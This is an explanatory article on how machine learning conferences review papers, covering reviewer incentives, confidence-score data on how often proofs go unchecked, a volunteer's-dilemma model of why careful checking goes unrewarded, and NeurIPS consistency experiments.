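# Reviewer incentives at machine learning conferences: unchecked mathematics and the proposed reforms

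## How do machine learning conferences review papers?

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds programs that learn from data, publish their main results at annual conferences. In peer review, other researchers read a submitted paper and advise the conference organizers on whether to accept it. The reviewers are unpaid and have a few weeks to finish, and most have submitted their own papers to the same conference.

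Three conferences cover all of machine learning: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence runs a broader conference, AAAI. Researchers who work on language submit to meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, such as ACL, EMNLP and NAACL.

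### Why a conference paper counts as a publication

Computer scientists submit complete papers to conferences and treat the conference paper as the final publication, with no need for a journal version. In most sciences, a conference talk comes first and the journal article that follows is the main publication. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, a study that the organizers of ICML 2026 ran with outside researchers, note that computer scientists often rate computer science conferences as highly as journals, or higher. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, attribute this to the speed of the field.

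ICML 2026's program chairs, the researchers who set the rules and ran reviewing that year, let authors publish accepted papers without attending the meeting, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*. These papers get no poster or talk but still appear in PMLR's *Proceedings of the 43rd International Conference on Machine Learning* (2026), which came out less than three months after the meeting.

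In a post on their rules for 2027, ICLR's program chairs write that institutions award jobs, tenure, grants and computing resources partly on the basis of publications. Hiring committees cannot wait the years it may take for the importance of research to become clear. An accepted paper gives doctoral students something to show employers when they may have little else. It gives company researchers, whose other work may never be made public, a credential they can take to their next job. Kim, Lee and Lee add that research funding often depends on publishing frequently at the top venues, which they think pushes some authors to submit unfinished work just to get reviews.

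Acceptance can also raise the number of papers a researcher may submit. Under ICLR's author guidelines for 2027, researchers may submit one paper if neither they nor their coauthors have published at a recognized venue. If they have coauthors who have, the limit is 20.

### The path of one paper

The ICML 2026 calendar, set out in ICML's instructions to reviewers, is typical. Authors registered an abstract, then uploaded the full paper by January 28, 2026 through OpenReview, the website where ICML and ICLR run their reviewing. Conference papers have a short main text. ICLR, for example, allows nine pages at submission, plus an appendix of any length, where long proofs usually go. ICLR's reviewers need not read the appendix.

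Conferences reject some papers without full review, which is called desk rejection, for breaking a rule or being plainly unsuitable. In a retrospective on its 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) reported 779 desk rejections, a high number that the chairs attribute partly to papers citing references that do not exist.

Assigning papers to reviewers came next and took two weeks. Reviewers listed their expertise and "bid" on the papers they wanted to read, while software scored how well each paper matched each reviewer's background. The chairs used this information to assign the papers, avoiding conflicts of interest between reviewers and authors.

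Reviewers then had four weeks, from February 12 to March 12. ICML aimed to assign each reviewer five or six papers and offered no reduced load. Kim, Deng and colleagues count 90,822 reviews of 23,918 papers in the main track, or 3.8 reviews per paper and a little over five per reviewer. Each reviewer summarizes the paper, discusses its strengths and weaknesses, and asks the authors questions. The reviewer also rates the paper from 1 to 4 on presentation, significance, originality and soundness, which is whether the proofs, experiments and claims are correct, regardless of their importance. The reviewer then gives an overall recommendation from 1 to 6 and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The confidence score covers both how sure reviewers are of their assessment and how carefully they checked the mathematics.

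Some reviewers don't submit their reviews on time. ICML's organizers added 486 main-track reviewers during the review period, and NeurIPS set aside a week in July 2026 for emergency reviews.

The author response, a short period in which authors answer their reviews before the decision, began on March 24. At ICML, authors could reply to each review in up to 5,000 characters, the reviewer could follow up, and the authors could answer once more. At ICLR, authors may also upload a revised paper during this stage. Reviewers can change their scores after reading the answers.

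The reviewers then discussed each paper with its area chair, without the authors seeing. An area chair is a senior reviewer who oversees a batch of papers, reads their reviews and recommends a decision in a short report called a meta-review. ICML 2026 had 1,728 area chairs, or about 14 submissions for each. One wrote in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* of having 16, more than at any earlier conference, and having to take time from daily work and weekends to handle them. Senior area chairs, one level up, press late reviewers, make standards more consistent across area chairs and settle borderline papers, according to ICLR's guide for them. The program chairs made the final decisions and sent them out on April 30, three months after submission.

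ICML accepted 26.6% of its 24,661 submissions. ICLR's 27.4% for 2026 is not directly comparable because it is a share of all valid submissions, including 5,042 that authors withdrew before a decision. ICLR accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that stayed to the end.

Authors usually resubmit rejected papers, and the conferences have staggered their calendars so that a paper can go straight from one to the next. ICML 2026's deadline fell after ICLR had announced its decisions, and NeurIPS reviewers started work on May 29, four weeks after ICML announced its own. ICLR 2027 then set a submission deadline of September 25, with reviews out on November 5 and decisions due on December 16. A persistent author can put one paper before three sets of reviewers in a year, which takes around a dozen reviews in total.

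AAAI and the computational linguistics conferences depart from this pattern. AAAI reviews in two phases. For its 2026 conference, reviewers had three weeks in August 2025 to write two reviews of each paper, and an AI system added a third, unscored review. AAAI rejected the weakest papers in mid-September, and the rest went on to the second phase. The computational linguistics conferences use rolling review, accepting submissions all year or in frequent cycles instead of at one annual deadline. Authors send a paper to a central service, ACL Rolling Review, and then commit the reviewed paper to a particular conference.

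### Who can see what

In single-blind review, reviewers know who the authors are, but authors do not know who the reviewers are. Double-blind review hides each side's identity from the other. In open review, anyone can read the reviews and sometimes add public comments.

The "blind" terms concern names and "open" concerns the text, so a conference can be double-blind and open at once. ICLR is. Its reviews go on the web without the reviewers' names, any logged-in reader may comment under their own name, and after the decisions ICLR reveals the authors of every paper, including the rejected ones. ICML is double-blind too, but it keeps reviews private until the decisions and then publishes those of accepted papers, along with those of rejected papers whose authors agree. (The OpenReview website hosts both kinds of conference, and its name says nothing about which rules apply.)

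Double-blind review does not reliably hide who wrote a paper, because both conferences allow authors to post their papers publicly under their own names while reviewers are reading the anonymous copies. ICML asks reviewers not to look for the public versions but concedes that it cannot enforce this.

### Who reviews

ICML's program chairs invite some reviewers ahead of time, area chairs recruit others during the reviewing period, and the rest come from authors, most of whom must provide a reviewer in return for submitting a paper. A reviewer needs the research experience of a second-year graduate student and two published papers as a primary author. ICML encourages first-time reviewers to find a mentor, such as their supervisor, to oversee their work. An area chair must be at least as senior as a junior professor, or the equivalent in industry.

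ICLR requires even less of its reviewers for 2027, only one accepted paper in any of about two dozen conferences and journals. A student whose first paper appeared last year can therefore review this year, and may have to. ACL Rolling Review widened its reviewer criteria in August 2026. In its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), it also proposed mentors for new reviewers and a way for people who have so far only helped a named reviewer to become full reviewers.

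In a survey that Kim, Deng and colleagues ran after ICML 2026, 37% of the respondents who gave their position were PhD students, 33% were faculty members, 15% were industry researchers and 14% were postdoctoral researchers. The sample includes 160 area chairs, so the share of students among reviewers alone is probably higher. Of the reviewers who replied, 72% were also authors at the same conference. The most common level of experience was two or three earlier rounds of reviewing at ICML, NeurIPS or ICLR. The reviewers volunteered to take the survey, and 41% of them had received ICML's top reviewing award, compared with 25% of all reviewers, so the survey over-represents keen reviewers.

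The number of authors has grown faster than the number of people able to review their papers. About 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no author on the conference's list of reviewers and chairs. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers that did have such an author, though the chairs say many of the accepted ones were excellent. ACL Rolling Review received roughly 17,000 submissions in May 2026, and 38% came from authors with no available publication record, most of whom submitted a single paper.

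### How large the conferences have become

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and nearly four times as many in 2026. By 2025 most major AI conferences, including NeurIPS, were receiving more than 10,000 submissions a year. The table shows the most recent complete counts for ICML (from Kim, Deng and colleagues) and ICLR (from its fact sheet).

| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Area chairs | Accepted |
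|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | 823 | 3,704 (32%) |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 21,674 | 1,634 | 5,357 (27%) |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 17,886 | 1,728 | 6,552 (27%) |

ICLR's submissions grew by 68% in a year, while its list of reviewers grew by 18%. Not everyone on the list took part, since the chairs' retrospective attributes the 76,139 reviews to 18,054 people. By contrast, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI's program committee tripled to 28,000 for its 2026 conference. The conference received nearly 29,000 submissions from 75,000 authors, about twice as many submissions as the year before. AAAI removed the papers that broke its rules and sent the remaining 22,977 to reviewers.

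The submission figures circulating for ICLR 2027 are unofficial. Hiemstra (2026), a computer scientist, put the number at 60,000 in an October post on the social network Mastodon. He attached a screenshot of a post by the AI researcher Denny Zhou, who wrote that the conference had received more submissions than all its earlier editions combined and included a table ending at 55,972. Either number would be about three times the 2026 total. At four reviews per paper and the 2026 average of just over four reviews per person, ICLR would need more than 50,000 reviewers.

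So far the conferences have maintained the number of reviews per paper. The economist Li Gan finds in *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) that ICLR has kept to about four since 2021. Over the same period, reviews have become shorter than at their 2022 peak, and reviewers have reported less confidence in them. Either less experienced or busier reviewers would produce this pattern, and Gan's data cannot settle the cause.

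### What a review is for

Reviews serve three purposes. They help the conference select papers by telling the area chair which ones deserve attention, in a field that produces far more than anyone can read. They give readers some assurance that the results are correct. ICLR's chairs point out that this assurance matters more as journalists, companies and governments act on research they cannot assess for themselves. Reviews also give authors detailed criticism from someone with no stake in flattering them. ICML lists this purpose first in its instructions and asks reviewers for feedback that authors can act on.

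These jobs require different work. To select papers, a reviewer has to know the field well enough to judge whether a result is new and important, and can often form a view from the introduction and the main experiments. To certify a paper, a reviewer has to follow the proofs and check whether the experiments test what the authors claim. ICLR's chairs call correctness mostly objective and significance entirely subjective, and they concede that checking correctness can take a huge amount of work. ICML also warns reviewers that this is often the most time-consuming part. To help the authors, a reviewer has to spend time explaining problems clearly and suggesting repairs.

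Reviewers have limited time to select papers, check proofs and give feedback. A reviewer with five papers and four weeks has between five and six days for each, on top of a full-time job or a doctorate. Spending an afternoon on a doubtful lemma in one paper leaves less time for the other four. Only selection has a fixed deadline, because the program chairs must have a recommendation for every paper by the announced date. A reviewer can leave a proof unread or a comment vague and still submit a complete review on time.

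## How often do reviewers check the mathematics?

Conferences do not observe how reviewers read, so nobody knows how many proofs go unread. The most direct evidence is the confidence score that reviewers give with every review. In about 40% of ICLR reviews, the reviewer chooses a score that amounts to admitting they did not carefully check the mathematics and other details. Most of the other reviews have a score that leaves it unclear whether the reviewer did.

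### What the conferences ask for

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all ask reviewers to judge correctness. ICML is the most direct, asking reviewers of papers with theoretical results to consider whether the proofs are correct and rest on reasonable assumptions. In its 2026 guide, ICLR asks reviewers to determine whether theoretical and empirical results are correct.

At NeurIPS, how closely reviewers are expected to check proofs depends on a label that authors choose for their paper. For "Theory" papers, whose main contribution is their proofs, correctness is the primary criterion (NeurIPS, 2026). Reviewers are "not expected to verify every line", but they should examine the core arguments closely enough to be highly confident in the results. Most submissions carry the label "General". For these, NeurIPS asks whether the work is technically sound and the claims well supported, but does not mention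 proofs, although a General paper can still contain a theorem, such as a guarantee that a new training method will converge.

These standards are hard to reconcile with the rules on appendices. ICLR suggests that authors put complete proofs in the appendix, which reviewers are not required to read. ICML encourages reviewers to read supplementary material but does not require it. NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) let reviewers decide whether to read anything beyond the nine pages of main text, including extra pages in the same file. The NeurIPS handbook for the following year (2026) again makes reading supplementary material optional, but it gives data and source code as examples, so it is less clear whether reviewers may still skip proofs in an appendix.

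A reviewer who reads a theorem and a half-page sketch of its proof, and stops there, has therefore followed the rules at ICLR and ICML. The reviewer must still rate the paper's soundness. ICML requires a written justification only for the two lower ratings, "fair" and "poor", so reviewers can choose "good" or "excellent" without explaining what they checked.

ICLR's reviewer guide makes reading supplementary material optional, but the example of a good review it gives newcomers goes further. The reviewer, who leans towards accepting a paper on reinforcement learning, asks how a square disappeared between the second and third lines of a proof on page 18, and notes that an equation at the bottom of page 17 seems to rely on a restrictive assumption.

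### What reviewers report about themselves

NeurIPS and ICML use the same wording for their confidence scores in 2026. The table paraphrases it.

| Score | How sure the reviewer is | What the reviewer states about checking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Absolutely certain, and very familiar with related work | Checked the mathematics and other details carefully |
| 4 | Confident, and unlikely to have misunderstood the paper | Nothing |
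| 3 | Fairly confident, but may have misunderstood some parts | Did not check the mathematics and other details carefully |
| 2 | Willing to defend the assessment, but quite likely to have misunderstood central parts | Did not check the mathematics and other details carefully |
| 1 | Making an educated guess | Did not check the mathematics and other details carefully |

ICLR's public reviews show each score with its description, and the descriptions in recent years match these, though the conference's reviewer guide omits the scale. ICML drops the word "math" from the scale for position papers, which argue for a view and seldom contain proofs, so its chairs seem to have included the word deliberately for other papers.

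ICML's instructions allow a reviewer to recommend acceptance with a score of 5, which describes a "technically solid paper", while giving a confidence score of 3, which means the reviewer did not check the mathematics carefully.

Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, counted the confidence scores in ICLR's public reviews. Reviewers chose 4 or 5 in 59.2% of reviews in 2023, 59.5% in 2024 and 60.2% in 2025. In the other 40% or so, about 18,000 reviews in 2025, they chose a score that means they did not check carefully. The share hardly changed while the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 11,423, so these scores give no sign that reviewers became less careful as the conference grew.

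Arbuzov and colleagues do not report the share of reviews at level 5, the only score that asserts a careful check, and no published count seems to exist. Their other figures do narrow it down. In 2025 the mean confidence score was 3.66. Let *p* be the share of reviews at level 5 and *r* the average score among the 39.8% of reviews at level 3 or below. Then

5*p* + 4(0.602 − *p*) + 0.398*r* = 3.66, so *p* = 1.252 − 0.398*r*.

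Since *r* is at most 3, at least 6% of reviews were at level 5. If a fifth of the less confident reviewers chose 2 and the rest chose 3, the share at level 5 was about 14%. If half of them chose 2, it was about 26%. A share much higher than that would mean that most of the less confident reviewers thought they had probably misunderstood central parts of the paper.

This leaves at least a third of all reviews at level 4, and a reviewer at that level may have worked through every line of a proof or skipped it.

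If 14% of reviews were at level 5 and they were spread at random, about 55% of papers with four reviews would have no reviewer who claimed to have checked the details carefully. The real share is probably higher, because level 5 reviews are likely to cluster on the papers that reviewers find easier.

### Papers that depend on proofs

These percentages cover all ICLR papers, and the scale refers to "math/other details", so a reviewer who chooses 3 for a paper with no theorems may only mean that they did not examine the experimental settings. The more important question is what reviewers do when a paper's main claim is a proof.

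Gan classified ICLR submissions from their abstracts and found that about 12% were based on proofs and about 52% on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. Reviewers reported lower confidence on the proof-based papers, but Gan reports average scores, which cannot show whether fewer reviewers checked the proofs. The average could be lower because fewer reviewers chose 5 and claimed a careful check, or because more chose 3 instead of 4 and admitted that they did not check. It could also be lower because reviewers shifted among the three lowest scores, which would not change how many claimed a careful check or how many admitted not checking.

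Gan estimates that the gap in confidence grew by 0.06 points on the five-point scale after 2023, with a standard error of 0.017. But the gap was already widening between 2018 and 2023, and compared with 2023 alone the change is 0.022 points, with a standard error of 0.023, which is too small to distinguish from zero. There is therefore little reason in these data to blame the recent surge in submissions.

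The 12% also understates how much mathematics reviewers face. Many papers present a new method, test it on benchmarks and add a theorem about why it works. Gan's categories sort papers by their main claim, so most of these would not count as proof-based. Reviewers can easily treat such a theorem as secondary, even when the authors use it to justify the method.

### How far to trust the scores

A confidence score combines how certain the reviewer is, how well they know the related work, and how carefully they checked, which don't always go together. A mathematician from a neighbouring field might verify every step of a proof without knowing whether the result is new, and no score fits that reviewer. Level 5 requires familiarity with the literature, and choosing level 3 would mean saying they had not checked carefully. The scale also doesn't fit an expert who is sure from the abstract that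 a result is old but hasn't checked the proof.

Confidence scores may also reflect a reviewer's temperament. Some reviewers rarely feel absolutely certain of anything, however long they spend on a paper. NeurIPS tells area chairs to judge the quality of a review instead of relying on its confidence score, because the score may be "more a measure of personality".

Reviewers also have some reason to exaggerate how carefully they checked, because area chairs see the scores, and at ICLR so does the public, although without the reviewer's name. Few people would claim to have been less careful than they were, so an admission of not checking is more believable than a claim to have checked. The 40% is therefore probably an underestimate, although cautious experts who choose 3 after a careful reading raise it.

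Reviewers' confidence scores do carry some information. Arbuzov and colleagues found that two confident reviewers of the same paper agreed more than two less confident ones did, and that reviewers at level 5 were less generous than those at level 4. Clear acceptances (8 or 10 out of 10) made up 5.4% of ratings at level 5 and 7.6% at level 4 in 2025, compared with 9.8% and 12.2% in 2023. Level 5 reviewers may check more carefully and find faults that others miss. Experts may also be harder to impress, whether or not they check anything, and the ratings cannot separate the two explanations.

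A better measure would be a separate question about checking, like the one on ICLR's 2020 review form. Reviewers could answer that they had carefully checked the correctness of the derivations and theory, had assessed whether they were sensible, or had not assessed them. The middle answer is useful because it probably describes what many reviewers do. Other questions covered reviewers' experience in the area and how thoroughly they had read the paper. Nobody appears to have published a count of the answers, although the reviews are still public. ICLR dropped the question the following year.

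The ICML (2020) review form from the same year also rated expertise and confidence separately. Its confidence question asked how carefully the reviewer had read the paper and checked the important points, but did not mention mathematics. By 2026 ICML had adopted the NeurIPS wording, which mentions mathematics but combines expertise and confidence in one score.

### What reviewers write about

These self-reports can be checked against the text of the reviews. For *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) collected the reviews of 3,900 papers from ICLR (2017 to 2025) and NeurIPS (2021 to 2024). They used a large language model (LLM) to split the reviews into separate points and sort them into 23 subcategories of quality, clarity, significance, originality and policy.

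The average reviewer commented on 5.1 of the 23 subcategories. A paper's reviewers together covered 9.2 on average, or 40%. Adding reviewers increases coverage, but less than it would if they divided the work, because they tend to raise the same subjects. The subcategories most closely tied to the overall score were the originality of the method and analysis, the experiments, the comparisons with other work, the writing, and whether the results beat the best existing ones.

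Reviewers did not necessarily ignore the subjects they left out of their reviews. Some of the 23 subjects do not apply to every paper, and a reviewer who reads a proof and finds nothing wrong may not mention it. Deng and colleagues also chose equal numbers of papers from each of four score bands, so very strong and very weak papers are overrepresented compared with a real conference, and an LLM assigned all the labels. Still, reviewers at NeurIPS and ICLR do not work through a checklist, so when no review mentions a proof, an area chair cannot assume that somebody checked it.

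The same data suggest that reviewers often read too quickly. Deng and colleagues judged, from the area chairs' meta-reviews, that 37% of the reviews contained at least one wrong point that the paper's authors had disputed. Most of these disputes came from reviewers misunderstanding the paper or missing a detail. Authors have an interest in calling a criticism a misunderstanding, and a short meta-review is a crude way to settle a technical argument, so the true share could be quite different. But if reviewers often miss what is written in plain prose, they probably do no better with a thirty-page appendix.

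### Does a reviewer need to check every line?

Some researchers would say that these figures matter less than they seem to, because an expert can learn a lot about a theorem without following its proof. The expert can test the statement on a simple case with a known answer, compare it with impossibility results, and look for the lemma that contains the main difficulty. If the result is implausibly strong, or that lemma needs an unstated assumption, an hour may be enough to find out. A full reading would mostly turn up mistakes the authors can fix, such as a wrong constant or a missing condition. ICML similarly tells reviewers to concentrate on major issues that affect the main contributions, and the NeurIPS standard for Theory papers is close to an official statement of this view.

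The argument is plausible for experts, but no experiment seems to have tested it by comparing quick and full readings of the same proofs. It also depends on the kind of error. Quick tests work well on false theorems but badly on believable theorems with faulty proofs, because a theorem that fits everything an expert knows gives no reason for suspicion. The next sections discuss how often each kind of error gets into published papers. The argument also assumes that an expert reads the paper. Reviewers at level 2 say they quite likely misunderstood central parts of the submission, so their quick reading cannot replace an expert's. Since reviewers are less confident on proof-based papers, the argument is weakest for the papers where it matters most.

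Theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do, has worked in a similar way for decades. Most papers at its leading general conferences, STOC and FOCS, consist of theorems and proofs. Authors must supply full proofs, but for many years the program committees told them that anything past roughly the first ten pages would be read only at the committee's discretion. Many theorists think that a conference reviewer should judge whether a result is plausible and important, and that the authors are responsible for its correctness. The committees used to warn in the forewords to their proceedings that they had not formally refereed the papers and expected most of them to appear later in journals in a more complete form.

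Light checking is safer in that system than in machine learning, partly because committee members routinely send submissions to outside specialists in the exact problem, who may be among the few people able to spot a bad step quickly. NeurIPS forbids reviewers from passing a paper to someone else to review, on the grounds that it could not check the substitute for conflicts of interest or include them in the discussion. A reviewer who needs an outside expert's help must have that expert formally invited through OpenReview.

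The other feature is the mathematical journal, whose referees can spend months on a proof. Theorists have traditionally expected these referees to check proofs in full, although many conference papers in the field never reach a journal. Machine learning papers usually don't go on to journal review, so when conference reviewers skip the appendix, no later referee is assigned to read it.

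## Why does careful checking go unrewarded?

A reviewer who spends two days on a proof and finds nothing wrong writes much the same review as one who skipped it. Both can say that the theory looks sound and rate the paper's soundness as "good". The careful reviewer loses two days of research time, and neither the area chair nor the authors can tell from the reviews who checked the proof.

### What a reviewer stands to gain or lose

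| Review | Time | What the reviewer gains | What the reviewer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough: follows the proofs and tests the claims | Many hours, sometimes days | A deeper understanding of the paper, perhaps an award | Falling behind on research, and a long argument with the authors after reporting an error |
| Passable: judges the idea, the experiments and the writing | A few hours | Perhaps the same award | Very little |
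| Careless: a few generic remarks, or text pasted from an LLM | Minutes | Free time | A complaint from the area chair and, at some conferences, rejection of the reviewer's own papers |

Conferences can punish careless reviews because area chairs can recognize them. In 2025 CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, rejected 19 papers because their authors included reviewers whom area chairs had flagged as "highly irresponsible". Conferences also try to reward good reviewing. Ten of the 14 major AI conferences that Kim, Lee and Lee examined published lists of outstanding reviewers in 2024, and four offered some compensation, usually free registration. But area chairs have no comparable way to tell a thorough review from a passable one, because they can only judge what reviewers write, and a reviewer who writes a page of comments on the experiments looks as diligent as one who verified a lemma.

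Awards also count for little outside the conference. According to *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026), publishing leads to tenure and promotion, while reviewing brings almost no reward. Schaeffer (2025), in *Alternative Reviewing Rubric for Machine Learning Conferences*, calls reviewing a "thankless job that pays nothing", despite having been recognized as an outstanding reviewer.

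Anonymity also keeps the quality of a review from affecting the reviewer's reputation. If a proof is wrong, nobody outside the conference learns which reviewers missed the error. Peng, Forde and colleagues (2022) argue in *Strengthening Subcommunities* that size makes this worse, because reviewers, authors and area chairs at a huge conference are strangers who will probably never deal with each other again. Reviewers therefore have little stake in the outcome, whereas in a small field they would deal with the same colleagues for the rest of their careers.

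Kim, Lee and Lee describe an imbalance of power between authors and reviewers. Authors suffer the consequences when reviewers reject their paper, whether or not it deserved rejection, while reviewers answer to nobody, and some neglect the work as a result. Kim, Lee and Lee stress that most reviewers are conscientious, but they do not measure how many are not.

Kim, Lee and Lee propose letting authors rate reviews, but their argument explains careless reviews better than it explains unchecked mathematics. Authors want recourse against a reviewer who dismisses their paper in three lines. They have no reason to complain about one who praises it without opening the appendix, and those who suspect a gap in their own proof may be relieved. Such ratings would therefore give reviewers little new reason to read proofs.

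Many reviewers work hard anyway. Righi and Takács (2016), in *The Miracle of Peer Review and Development in Science*, simulated a population of authors and reviewers and found that reviewers did best by writing low-quality reviews, even when authors cooperated. They could not explain how thorough reviewing survives. Curiosity may partly explain it. Kim, Lee and Lee say that many people start reviewing because it shows them new ideas and improves their own writing, but come to see it as a burden.

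### Four reviewers and one proof

All of a paper's reviewers benefit if one of them checks the proof, so each has a reason to leave it to the others. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses this kind of situation as a game in which one player's sacrifice is enough to benefit the whole group.

Suppose *n* reviewers independently decide whether to check a proof. Checking takes effort, mostly time, that each reviewer values at *c*. If at least one checks, every reviewer gains *b*, which includes the satisfaction of not endorsing a false theorem and the value of a literature they can rely on. If nobody checks, they gain nothing.

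Take the case where *c* is less than *b*. If the others are sure to check, a reviewer does better by skipping, and if the others are sure to skip, the reviewer does better by checking. When all the reviewers behave alike, the only equilibrium is for each to check some of the time. Let *q* be the probability that a reviewer skips the proof. A reviewer who checks gets *b* − *c* for certain. A reviewer who skips gets *b* only if one of the other *n* − 1 checks, which has probability 1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹. In equilibrium the two options are worth the same:

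*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹), so *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*.

The chance that nobody checks is *q*ⁿ, which equals (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). The table shows its value for different costs and numbers of reviewers.

| Cost of checking as a share of the benefit | Two reviewers | Four reviewers | Very many reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 81% | 87% | 90% |

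When the burden of checking is half the benefit, a lone reviewer would always check because nobody else will, each of two reviewers checks half the time, and each of four checks only 21% of the time.

The four reviewers could do much better by agreeing to each check the proof half the time. This would maximize their total gain and leave only a 6% chance that nobody checks. But each reviewer would then gain by skipping more often, so the agreement would not last without enforcement. An area chair could also name one reviewer to check the proof, but conferences ask every reviewer to assess the whole paper.

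When *c* is greater than *b*, nobody checks, however many reviewers there are. This is probably the case for most long appendices. Arbuzov and colleagues use three hours as a working figure for an entire review, and few people could work through thirty pages of proofs in that time. The check may still be worth doing for the group. If *c* = 2*b*, four reviewers would together gain 4*b* from it, and the paper's readers would also gain, but no single reviewer gains enough to do it.

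The model treats reviewers as identical, although an expert may need an hour for a lemma that would take a student a week. It also ignores that an expert who wants to use the theorem has a private reason to understand the proof, whatever the other reviewers do. *Effective Matrices, Decision Frames, and Cooperation in Volunteer Dilemmas*, an analysis of journal reviewing, adds that costs and benefits depend on whether reviewers see the task as part of their job or as an optional extra. A sense of duty could make *b* much larger than the rewards in the first table suggest.

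The model also assumes that one check is enough, but real reviewers often raise different issues. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) estimates that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that reviewers from the same pool would eventually raise about a paper, and a committee of three or four raises about 18%. These figures cover every kind of comment. If checks of proofs overlap as little, a second check is worthwhile, and reviewers who leave the proof to a colleague are relying on a check that may miss an error.

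Laboratory experiments have not supported the model's prediction that adding reviewers makes it more likely that nobody checks. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, had people play the game in groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts, but groups with no volunteer became rarer. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) summarizes the experimental research in the same way. Adding a fourth reviewer therefore probably helps, but less than it would if the other three checked as often as before.

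*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2019) reports a one-shot volunteer's dilemma experiment with groups of three to about 100 people. A high cost of volunteering reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups, so cost seems to matter in groups the size of a review committee.

### Does a careful review change the decision?

Reviewers might accept the extra work of careful checking if it led to better decisions. NeurIPS has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper.

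In 2014 the program chairs sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers completed the process and that the committees disagreed about 43 of them. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. If both had chosen at random, that share would have been about a quarter.

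Cortes and Lawrence, the program chairs, also split each score into a part shared by the paper's reviewers, a part that reflected how generous the reviewer was in general, and a remainder particular to that reviewer and paper. After they removed the effect of generosity, the shared part and the remainder were almost equal, so about half the variation in scores came from individual opinion. Reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. Among accepted papers, scores had no correlation with citations seven years later, but among rejected papers, those with lower scores received fewer citations.

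NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). The two committees disagreed about 203 of them, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected from random choices. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The correlation between the committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 after discussion between reviewers and authors.

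Much of this disagreement was about borderline papers, and in 48% of responses, area chairs and senior area chairs said that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. Of the 302 papers that at least one committee recommended, NeurIPS rejected four on those grounds, including one that the recommending committee had picked out for special attention. Four is a small number, but it leaves out errors that both committees missed. These rejections also show that a reviewer who finds a fatal error can change the outcome.

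At ICLR, first-round ratings have become a weaker guide to which papers are better. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the correlation between two reviewers' underlying judgments of the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027, where 1 would mean that they always agreed. They also simulated each year's conference, accepting the 32% of papers with the highest average ratings. They defined the top tenth as the papers that many independent reviewers would rate highest, which aren't necessarily the most correct. In the simulations, 13% of these papers were rejected in 2023 and 25% in 2027.

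Through 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before. Papers' ratings had moved closer together, with fewer high ratings and more near the cutoff, so the same disagreement had a larger effect. Between 2026 and 2027, most of the damage in the simulations came from changes at ICLR, which replaced its six-level rating scale with a four-level one and had about three reviews per paper by early November, down from nearly four. These results come from a model based on first-round ratings. Final ratings, which reviewers can change after discussion, showed no trend in noise from 2018 to 2025.

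A reviewer who is the only one to find a broken proof will usually start with a score well below the others. Arbuzov and colleagues found a lone low score on about three in ten of the ICLR papers that stayed in the process. Half of these reviewers later raised their scores, and ICLR accepted 53% of those papers. When the reviewer kept the original score, it accepted 19%. It is unclear from the records whether the score influenced the decision or followed it, but one firm objection does seem to affect the outcome.

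A low score may carry the same weight whether the reviewer has found a real error or misread the paper. The average rating is also the same whether a 2 took two days or twenty minutes. Careful reviewers change a decision only when they find an error, and if most proofs are correct, most of their checks will find none.

In ICLR reviews, the overall rating correlates most strongly with the score for contribution, followed by the score for soundness, according to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025). The same reviewer gives all these scores, as *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) notes in an analysis of 150,634 ICLR reviews, so a good general impression may raise them all.

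### Why authors add equations

If reviewers reward mathematics but seldom check it, authors have a reason to add mathematics that does little for the paper. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) use the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" to mean mathematics that impresses or obscures instead of clarifying. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing how reviewers behave, without approving of it.

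One common form of mathiness is the spurious theorem, which makes an experimental paper seem authoritative without supporting its main claims. Steinhardt gives an example from his own work, a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with the proposed algorithm. A vague definition can also conceal a problem in the theory, and a weak verbal argument can seem stronger because of the formulas around it.

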